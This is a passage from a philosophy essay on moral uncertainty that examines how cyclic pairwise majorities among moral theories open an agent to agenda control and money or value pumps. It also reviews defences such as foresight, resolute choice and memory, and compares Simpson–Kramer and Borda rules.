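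The rankings could be harder to find out. Philosophers publish their theories but not rankings of Jason's three applicants, and two people who accept the same virtue theory might disagree about which hire is more compassionate. The setter can avoid this problem by asking Jason to compare the applicants in pairs. Three questions are enough to find his cycle without knowing his credences or theories. A list of ten options would take at most 45 questions. Pairwise answers are not enough for the successive procedure on its stricter standard, because the setter also has to know whether any option is the favourite of theories that together have more than half of the credence.

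A setter's prediction errors add up over a long agenda. If a setter has a 95% chance of predicting each comparison correctly, and the errors are independent, a plan that needs 20 correct predictions has only a 36% chance of succeeding. A setter who sees each result before choosing the next comparison can adjust the rest of the agenda, so fixing the whole agenda in advance gives the agent some protection.

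Walks across a space of options require especially precise knowledge of the theories' ideal points. In the triangle of ideal points, stopping 1% short of the first mirror image leaves two theories only about 0.003 better off, and a small error about their ideal points could reverse either vote. If the setter stops 10% short, the improvement rises to about 0.027, and the option is still 0.52 from the centre instead of 0.57. An uncertain setter can therefore gain a margin of safety by moving the agent a little more slowly.

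### Tests on artificial agents

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simple programs to act on a mixture of utilitarian and deontological theories in versions of the trolley problem. In one version, the program could stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but first had to lie to his guard. With a standard training method, it often lied and then failed to push him, which was no better than doing nothing under utilitarianism and worse under deontology. The method estimated the utilitarian value of lying as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, where deontology often outvoted it. A method that accounted for the program's actual next action largely removed the problem.

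Ecoffet and Lehman also found that adding a "doomsday" option, which neither theory would ever recommend, could change the program's choice between the others when each theory's scores were scaled by how widely they varied. Whoever sets the list of options can therefore influence such a program without a majority cycle. The experiments used numerical scores and did not test pairwise majorities. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) comes closer to ordinal voting. It applies the Borda count, which scores options by their places in each ranking, to data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom self-driving cars should spare. The method seemed effective on average, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers formulated the ethical principles.

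## How a cycle becomes a certain loss

An adviser who knows that an agent's majorities cycle can steer her to the option he prefers. He can also lead her around the whole cycle with a series of offers, charging her along the way. Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent finds each offer acceptable when he makes it, but she ends up worse off than if she had refused them all.

### Mr. S. and the department head

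Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first money pump in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), and they credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. In their example, Mr. S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers each rank to the one just below it, because the extra prestige is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers the lowest rank to the highest, because $1,000 makes up for the lost prestige.

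The department head knows Mr. S.'s preferences and offers him the associate professorship instead of the assistant one for $25, then the full professorship for another $25. Mr. S. accepts both offers. The department head then remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, and offers to arrange that for another $25. If Mr. S. pays a third time, he will have the post he started with and $75 less.

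Each fee has to be small enough that Mr. S. still prefers the new post. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, assumes that such a fee always exists, because someone who prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin, however small. Losing money isn't irrational for a person who doesn't care about it, so the fee has to be something the agent wants more of, which doesn't have to be money.

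Majority rule is another source of cyclic preferences. Gustafsson describes a dedicated democrat who prefers whichever of two options most people prefer, so the democrat's preferences cycle whenever the majority's do. The preferences of an agent who follows the weighted majority of her moral theories can cycle in the same way.

### A pump that works on moral theories

*In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, 2014) describes a value pump, in which an agent loses moral value instead of money. The agent follows My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right. She has a third of her credence in each of three theories, which score three options as the table shows. The last row shows a1 after it has become slightly worse on every theory, here by 0.1, though any small amount would do.

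| Option she holds | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Theories that favour the switch to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | |
| a2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| a3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| a1, slightly worse | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1 and 3 |

She starts with a1. When someone offers her a2, she reasons that a2 is better on two of the three theories, so switching is right with probability 2/3, and she switches. The same reasoning takes her from a2 to a3, and from a3 to the worse version of a1. On theory 1, she loses 2 and then gains 1 and 0.9. The other two theories also give two gains and one loss, in different orders, and the total on every theory is −0.1.

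She is certain that her final option is worse than a1, because it is worse on all three theories and she is certain that one of them is true. How good the option is depends on which one, and she doesn't know that. The argument uses only each theory's ranking of the options, so it requires no intertheoretic comparison and the pump works even with ordinal theories. Her exact credences don't matter as long as each theory has less than half.

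The loss is certain only if the agent has no credence in any other theory that ranks the final option at least as high as a1. There must also be a change that is for the worse according to all her theories. In Jason's case, that change was the pointless month's delay, and the comparisons that led him from hiring C promptly to hiring C late formed a pump of this kind.

Gustafsson and Torpman used the pump to support My Favourite Theory, which cannot cycle unless the favourite theory does. Gustafsson later found, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), that this rule can also produce a related sure loss in expected moral value.

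### Who gains and who loses

The department head gains exactly what Mr. S. loses. Moral value is not transferred in this way, so it is less obvious who gains and who loses in a value pump. Suppose Ruth divides her credence equally among her three single-minded theories, and an adviser takes her through the following budgets, in thousands of pounds.

| Budget | Poverty | Animals | Pandemics | Adviser's fee |
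|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| First switch | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Second switch | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Third switch | 39 | 19 | 29 | 3 |

These budgets have the same pattern as the scores of a1, a2 and a3, so two theories favour each switch. The adviser gains £3,000. Ruth is no poorer, since she was going to give the money away anyway, but the people and animals it would have helped lose out. Her theories differ on which of them matter, but each of the three causes receives £1,000 less.

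Whether Ruth suffers a certain loss depends on what the adviser does with his fee. If he gives it to animal welfare, animals receive £22,000 in all, compared with £20,000 at the start. The animal theory then ranks the result above Ruth's first budget, so she has suffered no certain loss. An impartial theory counts a payment to an exploiter as a loss only if he does less good with the money than Ruth would have.

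Ruth could also lose money without anyone gaining. If every reallocation costs her £1,000 in paperwork, three annual reviews could take her round the same cycle and waste £3,000 with no adviser involved. Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that the exploiter's motive is irrelevant.

### How large the loss can be

The simplest way to increase the loss is to repeat the cycle. If the adviser makes every later option worse by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same and so do the majorities. Dougherty notes that enough repetitions would take all of the agent's money.

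The adviser can also take much more in a single round. For the last switch he needs the support of only the poverty and pandemic theories, whose causes receive £30,000 and £20,000 under the second switch. He could therefore offer £31,000 for poverty, £21,000 for pandemics and nothing for animals, and keep £38,000. The switch would still win, because two of the three theories favour it and pairwise majority ignores how much the third loses.

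A longer series of majority-backed switches can lose nearly all the money. Three switches took Ruth from an even split to a budget that left £87,000 of her £90,000 unspent. If the adviser kept whatever she didn't spend, that sequence would already be a money pump. He could then make it look more like the classic case by offering her £1,500 for each cause, which the poverty and animal theories would favour. Ruth would be back at an even split, but of only £4,500, and the adviser would have £85,500.

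McKelvey's theorem implies that majority rule itself does not limit the loss when every option is beaten by another. But a large loss, like any long walk, requires odd proposals and an agent who switches for small gains. The adviser must also be able to deliver every option he offers. Ruth must give up each budget for good, because all three theories would favour returning to the original even split as soon as it became available again. If her theories rank budgets by distance from an ideal point and the yolk is small, the adviser would also have to make a very long series of offers.

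### Pumping compared with agenda control

An agenda setter and the operator of a money pump both need to know which options beat which, and both rely on the agent judging each comparison by itself. They do different kinds of harm, because the agenda setter wants her to end up with a particular option, while the pump's operator may not care which option she ends up with, as long as she pays on the way.

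If the setter gets A hired, Jason has the applicant his virtue theory ranks first, so he may have done the right thing and can't be certain that the setter has caused him any loss. A pumped agent can be certain that she has lost something, and she can discover it much more easily, by comparing what she has now with what she had at the start. If Jason compared his hire with every other applicant, he would learn only that each of them loses to another.

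A policy that stops a pump may still let someone else control the outcome. If Ruth compares the status quo last and can still return to it, she can't be pumped, but an adviser may still be able to choose among the budgets that beat it. Similarly, an agent will refuse to complete a cycle of three if she never reconsiders a rejected option and counts a slightly worse version of it as the same option. She then keeps a3, so whoever made the offers has still decided where she stops. This policy also doesn't protect her against a long path on which every option is new.

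### Whether exploitability shows irrationality

As Mongin (2012) sets out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, the money-pump argument goes first from cyclic preferences to exploitation, and then from exploitation to irrationality. Philosophers have disputed both steps. The dispute about the first is largely over whether an agent can protect herself by looking ahead or keeping to a plan.

The case for the second step doesn't depend on how many exploiters there are. David Lewis made this point about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* quotes his remark that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that one can refuse to deal with them. On Lewis's account, the victim is irrational because they have two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, and the risk of losing money is only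 a symptom of this.

Similarly, the agent in the value pump would refuse to trade a1 directly for the worse version of a1, because every theory ranks it lower, yet she accepts each trade when the same exchange is split into three steps. Her moral beliefs are as consistent as Jason's, so any fault lies in the rule that turns those beliefs into choices.

On this view the size of the loss is unimportant. Gustafsson mentions Raymond Burros's complaint that the losses from a money pump may be negligible, and agrees with Frederic Schick's answer that paying anything for something one could have kept for free is enough. He also describes a pump that takes more than $1,000,000 from its victim. The size of the loss does seem unimportant if the question is whether the agent's preferences are rational. But it matters a great deal to the beneficiaries of Ruth's giving whether the loss is £3,000 or £85,500.

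Some exploited people are merely unlucky, however. Gustafsson accepts that losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality, and therefore requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. An agent who switches to a2 without knowing that a3 and a worse a1 are coming does not meet this condition. The simple pump is thus most likely to work on agents whose losses are the weakest evidence of irrationality. To answer this, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, present a pump aimed at agents who look ahead. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, also describes a pump that works despite foresight, but still questions whether exploitability must count as proof of irrationality.

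Another reply attributes the loss to the agent's trading policy rather than his preferences. Schick observed that Mr. S. could notice the pattern after two payments and refuse further trades. Edward McClennen observed that he could resolve in advance to avoid any exploitative series of trades. Either way he would keep his money and his cyclic preferences. This reply works better for Mr. S., whose preferences are separate from his way of trading, than for My Favourite Option, which is itself a policy for choosing. If following My Favourite Option in every choice leads to a certain moral loss, then calling that a bad policy concedes the objection. Its defenders would have to apply the rule to whole plans or say when the agent should stop following it.

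The most ambitious reply is that cyclic preferences can be rational. Davidson and colleagues argued against this without appealing to trades. They said that a rational choice selects an option that the agent prefers no other option to, and that Mr. S. cannot make one because whichever post he takes, he will prefer another. In 2013, Gustafsson developed this idea into a version of the pump with a single choice from all three options.

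Levy objects that preferences between pairs need not determine what somebody prefers among three. In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome, because he thinks staying at home looks cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Given all three, he can happily choose Rome. Jason could likewise judge C the best of the three applicants but think B would be better than C if only those two had applied. This defence is reasonable when he sees all the applicants together, but weaker in a money pump, where the offers come two at a time and he acts on his verdicts on pairs.

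Maurice might also say that his preferences don't cycle, because staying at home instead of climbing is a different option from staying at home instead of seeing Rome. Levy and Gustafsson both warn that, without some limit on such distinctions, nobody could have cyclic preferences, since any apparent cycle would disappear once the options were described more finely. Moral theories sometimes give a good reason to draw such a distinction. Once Jason has promised C the job, hiring B means breaking his word, and a theory that ranked B above C before the promise may oppose the switch afterwards. His majorities may then stop cycling. Ruth makes no promises when she revises a draft budget, so she can't escape her cycle this way.

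Brian Hedden's defence draws on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If both betray, they both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, but this doesn't show that either is irrational. Perhaps a person whose choices at different times add up to a loss isn't irrational either. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises because the players have different preferences, whereas Mr. S. has the same preferences throughout and ought to be able to coordinate with himself.

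Ruth's case is in between, as Jason's was under List's distinction between individuals and groups. Her theories disagree with each other, as the two players do, but she applies one rule throughout and makes every switch herself, so she seems to have less excuse than they do.

MacAskill and colleagues' own method for ordinal theories, a form of the Borda count, is open to the same charge. With all three applicants present it selects C, but if A drops out it selects B. If Jason were offered the applicants two at a time, he would go round the cycle just as he does under pairwise majority. MacAskill and colleagues reply that money-pump arguments are "of dubious cogency", and cite Arif Ahmed, who argues that agents with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation by regulating their own choices. Gustafsson answers in *Second Thoughts* that a very minimal form of backward induction (reasoning from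 the last choice back to the first) is enough to defeat Ahmed's proposal.

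## Whether looking ahead or keeping to a plan protects the agent

So far, Jason and Ruth have judged each comparison as if it were the last. An agent who knows the whole agenda can instead use backward induction to work out where each choice will lead. She predicts her last choice, uses that prediction to decide the one before it, and continues back to the first.

### Working back from the last comparison

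Suppose Jason compares A with B, then the winner with C. C would beat A but lose to B, so keeping A means hiring C and keeping B means hiring B. His first choice is therefore between hiring C and hiring B, and B wins by 60 to 40. Jason keeps B even though he has 70% credence that A is better than B.

| Order | Without looking ahead | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, then C | C | B |
| B against C, then A | A | C |
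| C against A, then B | B | A |

Looking ahead changes the result in every order, but the setter can still get any of the three hired. To get C the job, he now holds back A instead of C. But he needs to know whether Jason looks ahead, because if he guesses wrong, the applicant he wants won't be hired.

Looking ahead does protect the agent from the dominated option in Miller's example with four options. The order C, B, A, D led her to D, although all her theories rank C above D. If she reasons backward from the last comparison, she sees that D would beat A there but lose to B or C. Choosing A in the second comparison would therefore leave her with D, and since B beats D, she keeps B when A comes up. The first comparison is then a straight choice between C and B, which B wins. Over all twelve orders, B now wins in six, A and C in three each, and D in none.

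*Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control* (Banks, 1985) describes a shortcut that Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast devised. The agent goes through the agenda backwards, keeping the last option and then each earlier option only if it beats every option kept so far. The final one kept is the result. In the example, the agent keeps D, drops A because it loses to D, keeps B, and drops C because it loses to B. The shortcut also shows that the last option to enter can win only if it is a Condorcet winner, since otherwise some option that beats it will take its place.

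### What the setter can still reach

Shepsle and Weingast proved in 1984 that looking ahead puts some options out of the setter's reach. As Feld and colleagues report the result, a setter who has to fix the agenda in advance cannot obtain any option that the status quo covers. X covers Y when X beats Y and everything Y beats. Under the shortcut, the result must beat every other option the agent keeps. If the result were an option the status quo covers, the status quo would beat it and all the other kept options, so the agent would keep the status quo too. The result would then have to beat the status quo, but the status quo beats it. In the same way, any option on the agenda prevents the options it covers from winning. C covers D in the example, so D can't win in any order.

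In a cycle of three, no option covers another, so Jason gains nothing. The limit is more useful on a plane. An option always beats anything more than 2r further from the centre of the yolk, where r is the yolk's radius. If a budget is more than 4r further out than the status quo, everything it beats is more than 2r further out than the status quo. The status quo therefore beats all of those options too and covers the budget, which gives the limit of d + 4r.

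In the triangle of ideal points, 4r is about 1.15, so if the centre is the status quo, the setter can no longer reach the walk's third option, which is 1.51 from the centre. He can still reach the second option, which is 0.99 from the centre, by having the agent compare it with the status quo and then compare the winner with the walk's first option. The second option lies outside the triangle, so there are budgets that all the theories prefer to it, but none of them is on the agenda.

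Banks worked out exactly which options the setter can still make win. A chain starts with any option, adds one that beats it, then one that beats both, and continues until no remaining option beats everything in the chain. An option can win under some announced agenda if and only if it is the last option in such a chain. These options form the Banks set. When there is no Condorcet winner, the set has at least three members, so the setter still has a choice even if the agent looks ahead. The Banks set can be smaller than the uncovered set. In Banks's nine-option example, one uncovered option cannot win in any order.

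All these limits apply to the elimination procedure. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* found that other common kinds of agenda give the setter more influence even when voters look ahead. The successive procedure is an example. Looking ahead does help Julia under this procedure. She sees that rejecting the retrial would lead to an innocent verdict, so she accepts the retrial. An agent who looks ahead in this way always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. Jason, however, now hires whoever comes up first. If that is A, he sees that after refusing A he would choose B over C, and he hires A because A is better than B.

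### Who does the looking ahead

Committee members can each look ahead, but a moral theory only ranks options, so the agent has to plan for all her theories at once. At each comparison, she works out the final result of choosing each option, then adds up the credence of the theories that rank each result higher. In Jason's first comparison, the virtue theory's 30% counts for B, although that theory ranks A higher, because choosing A would lead to C, which it ranks last.

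Looking ahead is in one respect easier for the agent than for a committee, whose members have to find out one another's preferences. But she has to know the options and their order, and predict her own later choices. If every option remains available while she thinks, she can instead make the comparisons that the agenda skips. Looking ahead matters most when options disappear along the way, but then she is less likely to know what is coming.

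If applications reach Jason a week apart, he cannot work back from the last comparison because he does not know what it will be. Feld and colleagues say that voters facing an agenda of this kind have no real alternative to voting sincerely on each pair. Jason could guess who will apply later, but he would then be choosing between gambles, and a theory that ranks only the applicants may not rank those gambles.

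The agent might also add the options each theory ranks highest to the agenda before the comparisons begin. *Cycle avoiding trajectories, strategic agendas, and the duality of memory and foresight* (Miller, Grofman and Feld, 1990) analyses a committee in which any member can add options and everyone looks ahead. Whenever an option not yet on the agenda would change the result, a majority wants to add it. The outcome therefore belongs to the Banks set of all possible options, including those an adviser would have left out. It may still depend on who makes which proposal first.

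### Pumps that work on agents who look ahead

Foresight seems to stop money pumps as well. In the value pump from the last section, the adviser moved Ruth from (40, 20, 30) to (20, 30, 40), then to (30, 40, 20), and finally to (39, 19, 29), where the figures are thousands of pounds for poverty relief, animals and pandemics. The adviser kept £3,000. If Ruth knows all three offers in advance, she can predict that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would lead to (39, 19, 29). Two of her theories prefer (20, 30, 40) to that, so she accepts the first offer, refuses the second and pays nothing.

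Ruth has to predict what she will want when she reaches the budget she is aiming for. Surveying the available budgets and aiming for a good one without this prediction is what Gustafsson calls naive choice. Ruth might plan to stop at (30, 40, 20), reach it, and then accept the final offer because two theories favour it.

Ruth's defence works only if the offers stop once she refuses one. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz removed that condition by having the exploiter continue after a refusal. Suppose the adviser will make exactly three offers. Each one proposes the next budget in the cycle, or repeats the previous offer if Ruth refused it.

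With one offer left, she will accept it. With two left, accepting now will take her two steps round the cycle in all, and refusing will take her only one. She will accept, because two theories always prefer the budget two steps on to the budget one step on. With three left, accepting will take her three steps, to (39, 19, 29), and refusing will take her two, to (30, 40, 20). The poverty and pandemic theories prefer (39, 19, 29), so she accepts all three offers and pays the fee, even though she foresaw the whole sequence.

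This argument assumes that Ruth would still trust herself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. If she refused the first offer, which the argument implies is irrational, she might reasonably doubt her later choices, and a different prediction about those choices could make the refusal rational. Rabinowicz thought the pump was short enough to avoid this problem, but Dougherty points out that it arises as soon as she refuses the first of the three offers.

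Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed their simpler pump to avoid it. Jason's case can serve as an example. Suppose he can hire C at once, but an adviser who profits from delay gives him these choices, all announced in advance:

1. He can hire C after a pointless month's delay, or refuse.
2. If he refuses, he can hire A, or refuse again.
3. If he refuses again, he can hire B, or hire C at once.

At the third choice, Jason would hire B, since he has 60% credence that B is better than C. His second choice is therefore between A and B, and he would hire A, since he has 70% credence that A is better. That makes his first choice one between C with a delay and A, and he accepts the delay because he has 70% credence that C is better even with it. If he had refused all three times, he would have hired C a month earlier.

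This is the successive procedure again, with the dominated option first. The loss can be large. If Ruth starts with (40, 20, 30), the adviser can offer her (31, 0, 21), then (30, 40, 20), then (20, 30, 40), with each offer open only if she refuses the one before. She accepts the first and the adviser keeps £38,000, although she could have refused every offer and kept her original budget, which gives more to every cause.

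Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the process, so Jason needs to trust himself only at points he could reach without a mistake. Suppose he could reach all three choices without a mistake. At the second, he would know that he was going to hire B at the third, so refusing A would be a mistake. He therefore could not reach the third choice without a mistake. Now suppose he could reach the second choice without a mistake. At the first, he would know that he was going to hire A at the second, so refusing the delay would be a mistake. Refusing the delay is therefore irrational, whatever he thinks he would do after a mistake.

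*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* also describes a sequence that does not need the disputed assumption. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) avoid the assumption in a pump against people who dislike ambiguous evidence, so the technique applies beyond cyclic preferences.

An agent who never looks ahead escapes the simpler pump. When C is available at once, he refuses the delay because it is worse according to all his theories, refuses A because C beats A, and then hires B. An exploiter therefore has to know how the agent reasons as well as what he prefers.

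Dougherty's own money pump doesn't rely on predictions. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and her preferences between flavours cycle. She gets three offers, each to swap one pint for a flavour she likes better, and she pays a little for the first swap. Accepting any one of the offers gives her something she prefers, whatever she does about the other two. If she accepts all three, she ends up with the same three pints and less money.

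Ruth could face something similar if she ran three funds of £90,000, one with each of the budgets (40, 20, 30), (20, 30, 40) and (30, 40, 20). An adviser offers to move each fund to the next budget in the cycle, taking £1,000 from each cause in the last move. Two theories favour each change, whatever happens to the other two funds. Together the changes lower every cause's total from £90,000 to £89,000.

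Dougherty notes that the argument requires preferences between single items to stay the same whatever else the agent holds. This is true of theories that add up the money for one cause, but probably not of a theory that favors a balanced portfolio. The argument also requires that the decisions not influence one another. If accepting one offer would cause Ruth to accept them all, she should refuse it, because every theory ranks refusing all three above accepting all three.

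### Keeping to a plan

Jason could resolve at the start to refuse every offer and hire C at once, and then keep to that plan even though he would rather hire B when the time comes. McClennen called this resolute choice. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sets out McClennen and David Gauthier's case for resoluteness. On their view, a rational agent follows whatever way of deliberating best serves her concerns, and this sometimes involves carrying out a plan when another act would serve those concerns better. Jason's case seems to support them, because resoluteness leads him to hire C at once, while backward induction leads him to hire C a month late, which all his theories rank lower.

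By the third choice, the threat of delay has gone. Jason can have B or C, and he has 60% credence that B is better. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to choose against one's overall preference at the moment of choice, and that Jason's reason for adopting the plan no longer applies.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a hard case for defenders of resoluteness. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You get the money before you have to drink. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that, if you did well to form the plan, you should drink the toxin, although by then drinking it can only make you ill. Many people find this hard to believe.

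On Michael Bratman's more modest account, a planner should consider whether she will later regret abandoning her plan. This helps people who keep postponing their retirement savings, but it probably doesn't help Jason. If he abandons his plan and hires B, his majorities will still support that choice when he looks back on it.

Gustafsson considers several other versions of resolute choice. On one, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences. But Jason's preferences come from his credences, so he would have to become more confident in some moral theory because that suited his plan. On another, the plan removes his ability to do anything else. Gustafsson replies that binding oneself, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, is an extra option that the original sequence did not include. That is a fair reply if the question is whether cyclic preferences are rational, but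 in practice an agent who has such an option should often use it. For example, Jason could sign a contract with C before he talks to the adviser.

A resolute agent still has to choose a plan. Jason's plan to hire C at once loses by 60 to 40 to a plan to hire B. That plan loses to a plan to hire A, which in turn loses to the plan to hire C. If he adopts the first sensible plan anyone suggests and keeps to it, whoever suggests it has the power the agenda setter had before.

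Ahmed's rule of self-regulation is less demanding. As Gustafsson describes it, the agent must avoid, if she can, any choice that could lead by permissible steps to a result she would not have picked directly from everything available. If Jason could pick directly, he would not pick C with a delay, because C at once beats both C with a delay and everything that C with a delay beats. So he refuses the first offer, and none of his remaining choices involves a delay.

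Gustafsson answers that the proof above still shows the first refusal to be irrational, since Jason knows he would go on to hire A. Ahmed responds that the self-regulating agent still avoids exploitation. Gustafsson is right that this is irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational, but it is a good reason for someone like Jason to adopt the rule.

Gustafsson also has a pump that works on self-regulating agents. Suppose a fair lottery is about to assign Jason one of the three applicants. The adviser first offers him the same lottery with a month's delay for whoever wins. If Jason refuses, the adviser will wait for the draw and then offer to replace the winner with the applicant who beats them, after two months' delay. Jason would accept that swap whoever won, assuming the delay is too minor to change his majorities. Refusing the first offer would give each applicant an equal chance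 with a two-month delay, while accepting it gives the same chances with a one-month delay, so he accepts. Self-regulation doesn't forbid this, because he would not have picked either result over the original lottery and must end up with one of them.

### Remembering earlier choices

Unlike these ways of planning, a rule based on memory doesn't require the agent to know what is coming. Miller and colleagues describe a committee that adopts a new option only if it beats the current one and every option adopted earlier. Under this rule, Ruth would accept the adviser's first offer, (20, 30, 40), but refuse (30, 40, 20) however often he offered it, because it loses to her original budget. The rule also protects Jason from the simpler pump, as long as he doesn't look ahead.

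The agent must end up with either her starting option or something that beats it, so the rule gives her the same protection as comparing the status quo last. Earlier, the adviser led Ruth from an even split to a budget that left £87,000 unspent. With memory, any budget she accepts must give more than £30,000 to at least two causes, so she always leaves less than £30,000 unspent. On the plane, she can get no further than d + 2r from the centre of the yolk, even if the adviser reveals his proposals one by one.

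Miller and colleagues show that an agent with memory goes forward through the list, keeping each option that beats everything kept so far, while the Shepsle–Weingast shortcut for foresight does the same thing backward. An agent with memory therefore also ends up with an option in the Banks set, and never with one that another option on the list dominates.

The protection is weaker under Thomas Schwartz's suggestion that the agent compare each new option with everything she has considered, including options she rejected immediately. In the four-option example, suppose she starts with A and then considers D, B and C. She accepts D because it beats A, and refuses B because it loses to A. Under Schwartz's stricter rule she must then refuse C because it loses to B, which leaves her with D, the dominated option. If she compares C only with the options she accepted, A and D, she takes C.

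The order still matters when Jason has memory. If he starts with B, he replaces it with A, then doesn't replace A with C because C loses to B. If he starts with A, he doesn't replace it with B, but does replace it with C. Memory also doesn't protect him in the lottery. He refuses the one-month delay but accepts the swap after the draw and waits two months.

### Whether only reachable options matter

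According to a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. Memory and the main form of resolute choice both conflict with this principle. Self-regulation is compatible with it, since a self-regulating agent considers only results that are still available.

The case for the principle is clearest when we compare two people. Suppose Ruth and a colleague have the same credences, and both now hold the budget (20, 30, 40) and can switch to (30, 40, 20). Ruth used to have (40, 20, 30), which is no longer available, while her colleague started with the present budget. Under the memory rule, the colleague switches and Ruth refuses. Yet the switch would do the same for the poor, for animals and for future victims of pandemics whoever makes it. None of Ruth's theories gives any weight to the budget she lost,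 which is a sunk cost.

The best-known argument on the other side is Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children, and tosses a coin to decide who gets it. Before the toss, she is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but once Abigail has won, she prefers giving it to Abigail. The outcome she can no longer reach, in which Benjamin wins, seems to matter. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. The same reply applies to promises, so moral theories can take the past into account without breaking the principle. But it doesn't justify Ruth's memory rule, because the fact that she once held a budget doesn't make anyone's treatment unfair or break a promise.

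A better argument for remembering past options is that an agent who follows pairwise majority and considers only reachable options will, in some sequences, accept an outcome that all her theories rank below one she could have had. If she wants to keep pairwise majority, it seems reasonable to follow a policy that prevents such losses, even if it sometimes gives a worse verdict on a single switch. Rabinowicz would say that rationality applies to each action separately and so does not require this policy. The policy may still be a good idea, but it protects her only by making her choices depend on which options she held before, which is itself a form of path dependence.

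## Rules that rank all the options at once

Sequential procedures skip some comparisons, and the order determines which ones. Jason can avoid this by comparing every pair of applicants, writing down the margins and applying a rule that uses every margin. The order in which he compares the pairs then doesn't affect the result. But somebody still decides which applicants are on the list, and if the list affects the result, the agenda setter can influence the result by changing the list instead.

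### Choosing the option with the smallest worst defeat

The Simpson–Kramer method is a simple rule of this kind. The agent chooses the option whose largest defeat has the smallest margin. A loses only to C, by 70 to 30, B loses only to A, by the same margin, and C loses only to B, by 60 to 40. C's largest defeat is therefore by 20 points and the others' by 40, so Jason hires C, which is what MacAskill and colleagues think he should do. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so the method selects it whenever there is one.

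Adding dominated options to the list doesn't change which option this method picks. Suppose somebody adds the option of hiring C after a pointless month's delay. It loses to hiring C promptly by 100 to 0. No theory's favourite can lose by that much, so the delayed hire can't win. Any theory that ranks the delayed hire above another applicant also ranks the prompt hire above that applicant, so the delayed hire never beats anyone by more than the prompt hire does. The worst defeats of the original three options therefore stay the same.

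Removing an option works better for the setter. Jason wasn't going to hire A, but if A withdraws, B beats C by 60 to 40 and gets the job. A setter who wants B therefore only has to persuade A to withdraw.

Like Simpson–Kramer, any rule that selects a single winner from a majority cycle of three and follows the majority between two options is sensitive to the withdrawal of a losing option. One of the two losing options always beats the winner by majority, so it wins if the other is withdrawn. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, treats this kind of dependence on context as inescapable after Arrow's theorem and as a threat to the reliability of social choice. But some rules make it much easier to exploit than others.

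### When more credence makes the result worse

MacAskill and colleagues reject Simpson–Kramer for a different reason, which they illustrate with Jane's case, Tactical Decisions. Jane can bomb the hospital (A), bomb the factory (B), go in moderately armed (C) or go in heavily armed (D). These are her theories:

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | A, B, C, D |
| Partialist consequentialism | 3/16 | D, A, B, C |
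| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | D, A, C, B |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | B, C, D, A |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | C, D, B, A |

Now suppose Jane hears new arguments for the last theory and raises her credence in it to 5/20, keeping her credences in the other four in the same proportions to one another.

| Option | Worst defeat before, in sixteenths | Worst defeat after, in twentieths |
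|---|---|---|
| A | to D, 11 to 5 | to D, 15 to 5 |
| B | to A, 11 to 5 | to A and to D, 11 to 9 |
| C | to B, 12 to 4 | to B, 12 to 8 |
| D | to C, 10 to 6 | to C, 14 to 6 |

Before the change, D has the smallest worst defeat, but afterwards B does, even though the theory that gained credence ranks D above B. The extra credence makes D's defeat by C much larger and nearly erases B's defeat by A, but it isn't enough to make C win.

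MacAskill and colleagues think that no acceptable rule can behave like this. Hervé Moulin had proved that every rule that always selects the Condorcet winner sometimes behaves this way, so more sophisticated versions of the method have the same fault. The fault is serious in an agent who is still learning about ethics. It is harder for an adviser to exploit than a cycle, though, because he has to change Jane's beliefs by about the right amount.

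### Adding up the comparisons

The rule that MacAskill and colleagues prefer is one that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781. Under the Borda rule, each theory gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower, and the agent adds up the points, weighted by credence. With three applicants, a theory gives its first choice 2 points, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0:

- A scores 30 × 2 + 30 × 0 + 40 × 1 = 100.
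- B scores 30 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 40 × 0 = 90.
- C scores 30 × 0 + 30 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 110.

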